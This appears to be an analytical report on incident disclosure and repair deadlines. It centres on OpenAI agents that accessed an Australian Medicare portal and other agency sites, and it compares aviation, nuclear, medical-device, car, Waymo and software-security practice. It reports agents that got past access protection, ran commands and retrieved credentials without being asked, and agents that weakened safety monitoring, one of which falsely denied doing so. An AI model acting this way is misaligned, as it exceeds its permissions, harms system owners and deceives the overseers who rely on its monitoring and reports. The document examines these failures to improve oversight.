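According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The extra time didn't produce a reliable account. In its five-paragraph email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but less than three weeks later, its public post listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI also offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence in the email, which it could have done in August.

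In July, by contrast, OpenAI had published preliminary findings on the Hugging Face incident a day after learning of its role, and a week later it clarified what sort of model had been involved. Hugging Face also published a first notice while it was still working out what had happened. It added a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and later corrected parts of it, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The corrections did not obviously harm either company.

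Checking before sending a warning has some value, because a review of billions of runs will turn up many cases in which an agent did something odd on a website but got only public information. If OpenAI reported all of them, agencies would waste time on false alarms and might start to ignore the messages. But in this case, OpenAI knew of a specific flaw that let outsiders run instructions on a government server. Security researchers usually tell a system's owner about such flaws early and in private, because anyone else who finds the flaw in the meantime could use it.

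OpenAI also sent the warning to a poorly chosen address, an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it, but OpenAI had enough access to the government to find a better contact.

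### Twelve days inside the government

| Date in September 2026 | What happened | Time since the email |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI's email arrives | – |
| Friday 11, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's cybersecurity team sees it | 35.5 hours |
| Monday 14 | The team starts checking whether the flaw is real, while work to secure the website is under way | 4 days |
| Tuesday 15 | The team confirms the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity | 5 days |
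| Saturday 19 | The prime minister's office has heard by now | 9 days |
| Tuesday 22 | Services Australia reportedly contacts OpenAI for the first time, and officials hold a technical briefing with the company | 12 days |
| Thursday 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 14 days |

Services Australia checked the inbox once a day. A check on Thursday afternoon should have found the email within about 12 hours, so either nobody checked that day or somebody overlooked it. The weekend added two days before the team started testing the flaw, even though the agency has a 24-hour security centre.

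The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all heard about the incident only after nine days. The coordinator and the institute were the most likely to have recognised that an AI agent breaking into a government website was more than an ordinary software flaw.

The figure of 12 days comes from the Guardian, whose reporting Bot Mutiny summarises. An Associated Press story published by Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), supports the date. In it, Gallagher says that officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on Tuesday 22 September, and that until then the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done. Neither account mentions earlier contact between the government and OpenAI, though there may have been some.

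Services Australia could have asked for that briefing as soon as it read the email, because OpenAI had offered one. It seems to have wanted to confirm the flaw itself first, much as OpenAI had wanted to finish its own investigation. According to Information Age, government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to announce it.

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI had no record of it for the first 54 days, then took another 29 to tell the agency. The government told the public 14 days later. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government also needs someone to read such notices when they arrive.

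### What the agent reached

The breached website held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information. Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. He said it "was not sitting behind a particularly high fence," but the agent had bypassed the protection without anyone asking it to.

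Experts disagree on whether it was a hack. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, studied archived copies of the website and found that the portal had allowed guest access since March 2025. The portal's code directed visitors' requests for statistics to a page that needed no login, so the agent may have been partly following the site's instructions. Albanese said the agent had written data to a government database, but The Record suggested that this data consisted of charts of the kind the site creates for every visitor. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that it was "still unclear" whether this was a hack.

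The Record published its analysis before OpenAI gave a fuller account, in which it said that the agent had also run commands and retrieved credentials. If that is right, the agent went well beyond what guest access allowed. Bot Mutiny noted that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs by early October, so outsiders could not check OpenAI's account.

This uncertainty partly excuses OpenAI for wanting to investigate before calling the incident a breach. But it doesn't explain why the company said nothing to Services Australia, which knew better than OpenAI what visitors to its website were allowed to do.

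### The other agencies

OpenAI's agents had also visited the websites of three other public bodies, and OpenAI told them at different times.

| Public body | What OpenAI says its agents did | When OpenAI told it |
|---|---|---|
| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and retrieved settings and survey statistics | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Used a public crime map, which returned internal settings and logs | 18 September |
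| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Retrieved statistics that were apparently public, and failed to get past access controls | 24 September |

The institute heard about the Medicare breach on the day it became public. OpenAI says its agents' actions there fell below its threshold for disclosure, because the data they got seemed to be public. It hasn't published the threshold. An organisation would probably want to know that an AI agent had tried to get past its access controls, even if the attempt failed, because the next agent might succeed.

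ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported another case on 2 October. By 10 October, OpenAI had given notice of a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving around the world, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI therefore took months to find and disclose other cases besides the Medicare breach.

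On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI's plan to find problems faster depends on that monitoring, so agents that interfere with it could cause long delays like those of the summer.

### OpenAI's apology and promises

Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, and that the way it did so was also unacceptable. Marles called the breach a warning about technology "being developed without safeguards". Albanese raised the matter with Altman by phone before making it public.

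OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia*, dated 28 September 2026. It offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from a $1 billion cyber defence fund. It also set up its own Australian taskforce on AI and cybersecurity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). OpenAI expected the taskforce to finish its work by the end of the year.

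On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear. Kwon made several promises, according to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*:

- OpenAI will notify affected parties of a breach immediately and send them regular updates.
- It will review its agents' activity back to November 2025.
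- It will add more monitoring while it trains new models.

Kwon said the company had learnt that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI thereby abandoned its reason for waiting 29 days. But "immediately" could mean as soon as a monitoring system raises an alert or only once staff have confirmed a breach. OpenAI would also still decide which cases meet its unpublished threshold. On 28 July, two weeks before it recorded the Medicare breach, OpenAI had already said it would "continue to notify service owners directly".

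Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites. He said it would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner", but this can't be checked against a real case because the company had found none.

Kwon also said OpenAI would support laws that make reporting mandatory. Such laws would apply to OpenAI's competitors too, so a company that reports its failures promptly would no longer look worse than one that doesn't.

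### Australia's taskforce and planned law

The government set up a taskforce to investigate the breach, including whether OpenAI had committed a crime and why Australia's security agencies had not noticed it. It also referred the matter to parliament's committee on AI. Government agencies carried out a "rapid review", and the Department of Home Affairs told agencies to list their ageing computer systems. Services Australia had closed the Medicare statistics website by 24 September and moved the data to more secure systems.

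The government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. The law could respond to the Medicare breach by setting a reporting deadline, which OpenAI says it would accept. But the longest delay was the 54 days before OpenAI knew about the breach, and a deadline that starts at discovery gives companies no reason to look harder. It might even discourage them from looking, because they can only miss the deadline for breaches they have found. The law would address that delay more directly if it also required developers to monitor their agents during training and testing.

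The law could also name one official contact for such reports, with staff on duty at weekends. This would cost little and might have prevented most of the nine-day delay before the prime minister's office found out.

### Three researchers lose their jobs

On 9 October, three days after Kwon's testimony, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

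Part of the dispute is about METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both sides could be partly right, since a company can want its researchers to work with an outside evaluator and still object to how they shared a particular document. It is hard to judge without seeing the messages.

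The dismissals could still affect how quickly OpenAI responds to problems. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. On 27 June, OpenAI's response depended on whether a few people on duty thought a strange alert justified stopping a test. If employees become more reluctant to raise such concerns, or to discuss them with outside evaluators, OpenAI will probably take longer to find its next serious problem.

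### Dated intervals

The Hugging Face intervals start when OpenAI told the company that OpenAI's agents were involved. The Medicare intervals start with OpenAI's email and use Australian dates.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 11 July 2026 | 19 June 2026 |
| Discovery | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July | By 12 August, by OpenAI |
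| Notification | 20 July to Hugging Face; unclear for governments | 10 September to Services Australia, at least 29 days after discovery |
| Notification to acknowledgement | Same day | Reportedly 12 days (22 September); staff saw the email after 35.5 hours |
| Notification to containment | OpenAI began stopping the tests 1 day before notification (19 July); last known version of the research models shut down after 9 days (29 July) | At most 14 days (24 September), when the website had closed |
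| Notification to remediation | Unclear; OpenAI published its plan after 37 days (26 August) | At most 14 days for moving the data (24 September); unclear for the agents' behaviour |
| Notification to closure | Still open; California sued after 119 days (16 November) | Unclear |
| Notification to public disclosure | 1 day for OpenAI's role (21 July); the attack was already public | 14 days (24 September) |

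## Deadlines and repair times in aviation, cars, medical devices and nuclear power

OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. A US aircraft manufacturer must report a dangerous defect within 24 hours, and a nuclear plant must report a declared emergency within one hour.

Some older industries have fixed repair deadlines too, but mostly for parts that engineers expect to fail eventually, such as backup generators. When a fault is new, regulators usually restrict the product or stop its use until there is proof that the repair works. US regulators, for example, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 616 days.

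| Industry (US rules) | Reporting deadline | Repair deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 24 hours for manufacturers, 96 hours for airlines | 3, 10 or 120 days for many minor faults; otherwise set case by case |
| Nuclear power | 1, 4 or 8 hours | Hours or days, depending on what has failed; then the reactor must shut down |
| Medical devices | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | None fixed in advance |
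| Cars | 5 working days | None for designing a repair; about 60 days once an owner brings the car in |

### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs and can ground aircraft. Companies that hold an approval must report certain failures and defects, as the FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* explains. They must do so within 24 hours of determining that the defect occurred, according to the rule as quoted by ARSA (2023), a trade association for aircraft repair companies. Airlines must report each day's mechanical problems within the next 96 hours, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Reports due on a weekend can wait until Monday.

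The 24-hour reporting period starts only when the manufacturer decides that it has a reportable defect. In 2017, Boeing's engineers found that an alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. Boeing judged that the fault did not affect safety, planned to fix it in a later software update, and told the FAA only after the first MAX crash.

The FAA orders repairs through airworthiness directives, each with its own deadline. An emergency directive goes straight to aircraft operators and takes effect when they receive it.

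Airlines have standard time limits for repairing minor faults. The FAA approves lists of equipment that an airliner can temporarily fly without, and most items on them have a repair limit of three, ten or 120 days. An airline that misses the limit has to stop flying the aircraft until it makes the repair.

Behm (2026) told Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that a third of inspector posts were vacant at the FAA office that oversees United Airlines. At the office for SkyWest, a regional airline, manager turnover had delayed the resolution of rule violations.

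### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea. A faulty sensor had caused flight software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

| Event | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air Flight 610 crashes, killing 189 people | 29 October 2018 | – |
| The FAA issues an emergency directive | 7 November 2018 | 9 |
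| Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people | 10 March 2019 | 123 |
| The FAA grounds the MAX | 13 March 2019 | 3 |
| The FAA lifts the grounding | 18 November 2020 | 616 |
| The MAX carries US passengers again | 29 December 2020 | 41 |

The directive of 7 November gave airlines three days to update their flight manuals with instructions for switching off the motor that was moving the nose. It did not change the software or mention MCAS by name. This was a quick way to contain the problem, but it relied on pilots recognising the fault within seconds.

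In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the Boeing 737 MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The analysis assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would handle the fault correctly, according to a House of Representatives investigation published in 2020. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened about three months after the analysis.

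If the FAA had given Boeing 90 days from the November directive to correct the software, the deadline would have expired on 5 February 2019, 33 days before the second crash. Boeing would almost certainly have missed it, so the deadline would have saved lives only if missing it had led to the aircraft being grounded.

China grounded the MAX on 11 March and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the plane, but grounded it the next day after seeing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

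The FAA set no deadline for the repair. Boeing kept predicting an early return to service, and in December 2019 the FAA told the company that its schedule was unrealistic. Meanwhile, tests had revealed a separate problem in the flight-control computer. The final repair made MCAS compare readings from two sensors and limited how far it could move the nose. Boeing also had to separate some wiring, and pilots had to train in a simulator. Each stored aircraft then needed a test flight without passengers.

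Other regulators wanted their own proof that the Boeing 737 MAX was safe. The EU cleared it to return to service in January 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and sorts urgent reports by severity:

- **One hour:** the plant declares an emergency, or departs from its licence conditions to protect the public.
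- **Four hours:** the plant starts a shutdown that its licence requires, or the reactor's protection system shuts it down unexpectedly.
- **Eight hours:** the plant finds, for example, that a safety system could not have done its job.

A written report on most such events is due within 60 days. These limits applied in 2025. In May of that year, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months, so some of the limits may have changed since.

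An operator could in theory delay the one-hour report by putting off declaring an emergency, so the NRC also expects plants to be able to declare one within 15 minutes of their instruments showing signs of an emergency. California's AI law has no equivalent limit on how long a developer can take to decide that it has discovered an incident.

Nuclear plants also have the strictest repair deadlines of the four industries. Under a typical licence, a plant with two emergency diesel generators has 72 hours to repair one that fails. If both fail, it has two hours to get one working. A plant that misses the limit must stop the reactor within about six hours and cool it down over the following day or so. The licence sets these rules in advance, so they apply without a new decision by the NRC. The NRC can grant extra time if a shutdown would be needless or would add risk.

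A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why the limits differ so much. Suppose a plant needs its generators once in 30 years, and a working generator fails to start 2% of the time. During 72 hours with one generator broken, the chance of needing backup power and not getting it is about 1 in 180,000. During two hours with both broken, it is about 1 in 130,000. The two limits therefore allow similar risk. Calculating such limits requires decades of data on generators and power cuts.

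US reactors have run at more than 90% of their capacity in most recent years, so missed repair deadlines must rarely keep them offline for long. But a newly discovered kind of damage can take much longer to resolve. In 2001, the NRC asked certain plants to inspect their reactor lids for cracks by 31 December. The owner of Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. The reactor did not restart until March 2004.

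### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives manufacturers 30 days to report that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. The limit falls to five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A company that repairs or withdraws a device to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA within ten working days of starting.

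Many manufacturer reports reach the FDA late. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in the medical journal BMJ, examined more than four million reports from 2019 to 2022. The FDA received 71% of them within 30 days and 9% after more than six months. Many of the rest lacked usable dates.

The FDA ranks recalls by how badly the device could hurt someone, but the rank doesn't set a repair deadline. In June 2021, Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and enter the user's airway. Nine months later, the FDA was still dissatisfied with how Philips was informing patients and ordered the company to improve. Philips had sent the FDA only 30 reports linked to the foam in the decade before the recall, while the FDA received more than 100,000 in roughly the two years after it. Publicity explains some of that increase, but the FDA clearly couldn't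 judge the problem well from the earlier reports.

### How long do car defect investigations take?

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*49 C.F.R. PART 573*), a car manufacturer must report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that it exists. The limit is more than half a century old. In *FMVSR INTERPRETATION*, Carter (1971) replied to a truck manufacturer that wanted 15 days instead.

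The manufacturer then has 60 days to write to owners about the defect, even if it has no repair to offer yet, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). Once a repair is available and the owner brings the car in, federal law treats a failure to repair it within 60 days as evidence that the manufacturer took too long.

If a manufacturer doesn't recall a car voluntarily, NHTSA can investigate. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that NHTSA missed its own targets in 26 of 27 such investigations from 2018 and 2019, and in seven of eight from 2021.

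| Type of investigation | Target (days) | Average days open, 2018–2019 | Average days open, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at a suspected defect | 120 | 617 | 296 |
| Detailed engineering analysis | 365 | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Response to a petition from the public | 120 | 339 | 175 (one case) |
| Check on whether an earlier recall worked | 120 | 488 | None in sample |

The averages understate the delay because eleven of the 27 older investigations and four of the eight newer ones were still open when the auditors counted. The newer investigations look quicker partly because they had less time to run before the count.

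NHTSA staff blamed delays on limited resources, layers of internal review, and manufacturers that asked for more time. They also said managers needed time to word refusals of petitions tactfully. NHTSA took 695 days to turn down one petition. In another case, a manufacturer asked for an extension in April 2021 and a manager agreed that month, but nobody told the investigator. The paperwork was not ready until four months after the manufacturer's answers were due.

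NHTSA replied that it does not wait for an investigation to close before it acts, according to ProgramBusiness' *NHTSA Failed to Complete Defect Probes in Timely Manner, Government Audit Finds*. The auditors' figures partly support this. In 2019, NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls but opened only 88 investigations, because manufacturers often started a recall after informal discussions. Slow investigations probably do the most harm when a manufacturer disputes that its car is defective.

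### A third of recalled cars stay unrepaired

Manufacturers repaired an average of 65.8% of the vehicles they recalled between 2012 and 2022, according to NHTSA. Of the passenger vehicles recalled in 2018, 69% had been repaired by 2021, according to a 2024 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The repair rate is generally around 87% for cars up to three years old.

People who buy older cars secondhand rarely visit the dealers who could tell them about a recall. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with an outstanding recall might not have been getting its letters. NHTSA cannot force owners to have their cars repaired. As a result, a third of recalled cars can remain on the road unrepaired even when the manufacturer designs a repair promptly.

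### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in American cities. It owns its cars, so it can update their software without finding individual owners or waiting for them to visit a dealer, much as an AI developer can change a hosted model. Its record is a better guide to AI than that of ordinary carmakers, because its repairs have to change how software behaves in widely varying situations.

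| Problem | First event listed | Limits on use | Software repair | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | None known | 5–17 November 2025 | Decided 2 December 2025 |
| Driving into freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Freeway limits in April and again on 19 May | 16–29 June 2026 | Decided 8 June 2026 |
| Driving into floodwater | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall | Decided 24 April 2026 |
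| Misreading police directing traffic | Unclear | None known | Finished 6 November 2026 | Filed 19 November 2026 |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | Between 1 October and 6 November 2026 | 11 November in California; nationwide by 17 November | None by 30 November | Filed 19 November 2026 |

On 20 April, an empty Waymo taxi encountered a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. By the end of that day, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated the maps for every affected car. NHTSA recorded this as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final remedy. In the meantime, the cars could keep operating except in conditions where they might encounter the same danger.

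The freeway problem has been harder to fix. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

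Waymo's safety board reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo's report to NHTSA is dated 12 June, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement. It met the five-working-day deadline but came 25 days after the incidents in the Bay Area. In an early version of the filing, submitted on 17 June, Waymo described the planned repair only in general terms and promised an update once it had deployed the repair.

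All of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software by 29 June, 42 days after the May incidents. The update helped the cars recognise construction zones and slow down in them. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. The return seems to have been gradual, because *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) was still reporting the restart on 29 July.

All 3,871 affected cars got the repair within two weeks of its release, a completion rate well above what ordinary carmakers achieve. But Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

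### California takes Waymo off its freeways

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV cited three cars that had entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another that tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. It called the incidents an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that similar ones in May had already led to restrictions and repairs, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

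It is unclear how quickly the DMV acted because sources disagree on the date of the Burlingame incident. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates it to 5 November, six days before the DMV's order. KQED places it in the same week as the order, which fits the three incidents of 9 November in Waymo's recall filing. If the filing describes the same cars, the DMV took two days. The DMV did not announce the order until 17 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

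The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. One was for intersections where police direct traffic, and Waymo had finished that repair 13 days earlier (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The freeway recall covered 4,488 cars and still had no final repair on 30 November.

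To get back on California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV hasn't said how reliable the cars must be or how long its review will take. Still, these requirements are more specific than anything the US government published for Anthropic during the Fable 5 suspension.

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so the ban may be leading some passengers to take more dangerous rides. But that figure covers all of Waymo's driving and isn't specific to passengers' own cars or to road crews. The people most at risk in a closed lane are construction workers, who never chose to ride in a Waymo. The DMV acted even though nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents.

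Waymo's school bus repair may also have failed. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had stopped the cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the repair. NHTSA aims to finish such inquiries within 120 days, which would be by about March 2027. If this one takes as long as the average in the auditors' 2018–2019 sample, it will finish in spring 2028.

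### Licences, product counts and known faults

The DMV could act within days because Waymo needs its permission to operate. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) lists the roads and conditions the DMV has approved, so the DMV could remove freeways and leave the rest. California's 2026 rules also let local emergency officials declare temporary no-go areas, and companies that don't comply risk losing some or all of their permit, according to Sierra Daily News. The NRC and the FAA have similar power over reactors and aircraft.

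NHTSA doesn't approve car models before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA has to build a case to get a recall that the manufacturer opposes. This is probably part of the reason NHTSA took hundreds of days and the DMV took only a few. The US doesn't license AI models either, which is why the Commerce Department had to use export law to suspend Fable 5.

Calculating a recall's completion rate requires knowing how many products need the fix. NHTSA knows that a third of recalled cars remain unrepaired because manufacturers know how many they sold and report how many they have fixed. Waymo could confirm that every car had the new software. Nobody can calculate a completion rate for an open-weight AI model, because its developer doesn't know how many copies exist.

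Fixed repair times depend on knowing how a product fails. The NRC can allow 72 hours to repair a broken generator because engineers know what the generator does, what happens without it, and how to tell that it works again. The FAA did not know this about MCAS in November 2018, and it badly misjudged how pilots would respond. Waymo knew what its cars were doing wrong in May 2026, but fixing their response to one arrangement of cones did not guarantee that they would respond correctly to the next.

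### Dated intervals

For the 737 MAX, notification means Boeing's first bulletin to airlines about the fault. For Waymo, it means the company's recall report to NHTSA, which it filed after restricting its cars.

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Waymo's June 2026 freeway recall | Waymo's November 2026 freeway recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | May 2017, when the aircraft entered service | By 11 April 2026 | By 6 November 2026 |
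| Discovery | By 6 November 2018 | By 20 April 2026 | Unclear |
| Notification | 6 November 2018 | 12 June 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Notification to acknowledgement | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Notification to containment | 1 day for the FAA's directive (7 November), which failed; 127 days for the US grounding (13 March 2019) | Waymo restricted freeway driving 24 days before notification (19 May) | California acted 8 days before notification (11 November) |
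| Notification to remediation | 743 days (18 November 2020) | 17 days (29 June), but similar incidents followed | No repair after 11 days (30 November) |
| Notification to closure | 743 days in the US (18 November 2020) | No formal closure known | Still open on 30 November |
| Notification to public disclosure | At most 1 day (7 November 2018) | At most 6 days (18 June) | Already public |

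## Deadlines and repair times in cybersecurity and banking

A software company that learns of a security flaw often has 90 days to fix it before the person who found it publishes the details. From 7 December 2026, US federal agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws in their own systems within three days. Cybersecurity therefore has fixed repair deadlines even for new faults. Regulators of cars and aircraft mostly avoid such deadlines.

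Bank supervision is closer to the talks over Claude Fable 5. Examiners issue findings on what a bank must fix, set a date for each repair, and decide when the bank has done enough. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed in March 2023.

| Rule | Who has to act | Reporting deadline | Repair deadline | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's disclosure policy | Software makers | None | 90 days, or 7 if attackers already use the flaw | Google publishes the details |
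| US patching directive | Federal civilian agencies | None for individual flaws | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next upgrade | No known penalty |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | 24 and 72 hours | None in days | Fines, apparently from December 2027 |
| US bank supervision | Banks | 36 hours for serious computer incidents | Set separately for each finding | Confidential agreements, then public orders and fines |

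### The 90-day convention

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes the details after an agreed time. The delay gives the software's maker time to write a patch, and the threat of publication discourages the maker from putting the work off.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known deadline for fixing a flaw. Under its *90+30 policy*, Google publishes the details of a flaw after 90 days if the company hasn't released a patch. If the company releases a patch in time, Google waits another 30 days so that users can install it. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

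Google also allows software companies an extension of up to 14 days. It introduced the extension in 2015, after publishing flaws that Apple and Microsoft had failed to fix in time, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). To get the extension, a company had to ask before the deadline and name the day it would release the patch.

In July 2025, Google's Project Zero announced that it would also name the company and product and publish the deadline within about a week of each report (Willis, 2025). On 3 November 2026, its *Reporting Transparency* page listed a deadline of 28 January 2027 for Apple to fix flaws reported on 30 October. Anyone can use the page to see whether Apple is late. Google hasn't shortened its 90-day deadline, although AI has sped up the search for flaws.

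### PHP: from private report to attack

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, its developers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif, a security company, and OpenAI separately report the problem | 0 |
| 24 August | Wiz, another security company, reports further ways to attack | 13 |
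| 18 September | OpenAI reports more | 38 |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack | 67 |
| 20 October | Details leak | 70 |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches, a day early | 71 |
| 26 October | By now, attacks have succeeded against decoy servers | 76 |

The repair took 71 days from the first report, which would have met Google's 90-day limit. But a PHP developer had noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while fixing a problem found in an outside audit, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Counting from then, the repair took about two years.

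Nobody knew in 2024 how to turn the flaw into an attack, and each possible repair had a drawback, such as breaking other software that relied on PHP. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that pays for much of this work, called the delay a "structural failure". The team has since begun moving to majority decisions.

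A 90-day deadline starting in 2024 might have forced a decision, but it might also have led to a hasty patch that broke thousands of websites to fix a flaw nobody could exploit. The team had good reason to hurry only after Calif showed that an attack was possible.

PHP's developers gave the patches to large web hosts and software distributors in advance. Everyone was supposed to keep quiet until Thursday 22 October. On Tuesday afternoon, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online, followed by screenshots. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP released the patches early because several people had chosen not to wait, according to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got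 wrong, from inside the PHP security team*.

OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that decoy servers received their first request that looked like an attack about seven hours after the leak began. The patches were released 16 hours later. Early on Wednesday, the software distributor Chainguard gave the repair to its customers before the official release. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study Chainguard's version while everyone else waited.

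Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks justified the company's early release. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, which suggests that at least one attacker already knew about the flaws. This gives Chainguard's argument some support, but the company's early release protected only its own customers.

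The mass break-ins that people feared didn't happen in the first week. Cloudflare, which protects websites, had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said none had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). By 26 October, a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that he had deliberately made easy to attack, but nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

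In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) concludes that coordinated disclosure worked, since the flaws stayed largely secret until the largest hosts had the patches. He also thinks luck helped, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

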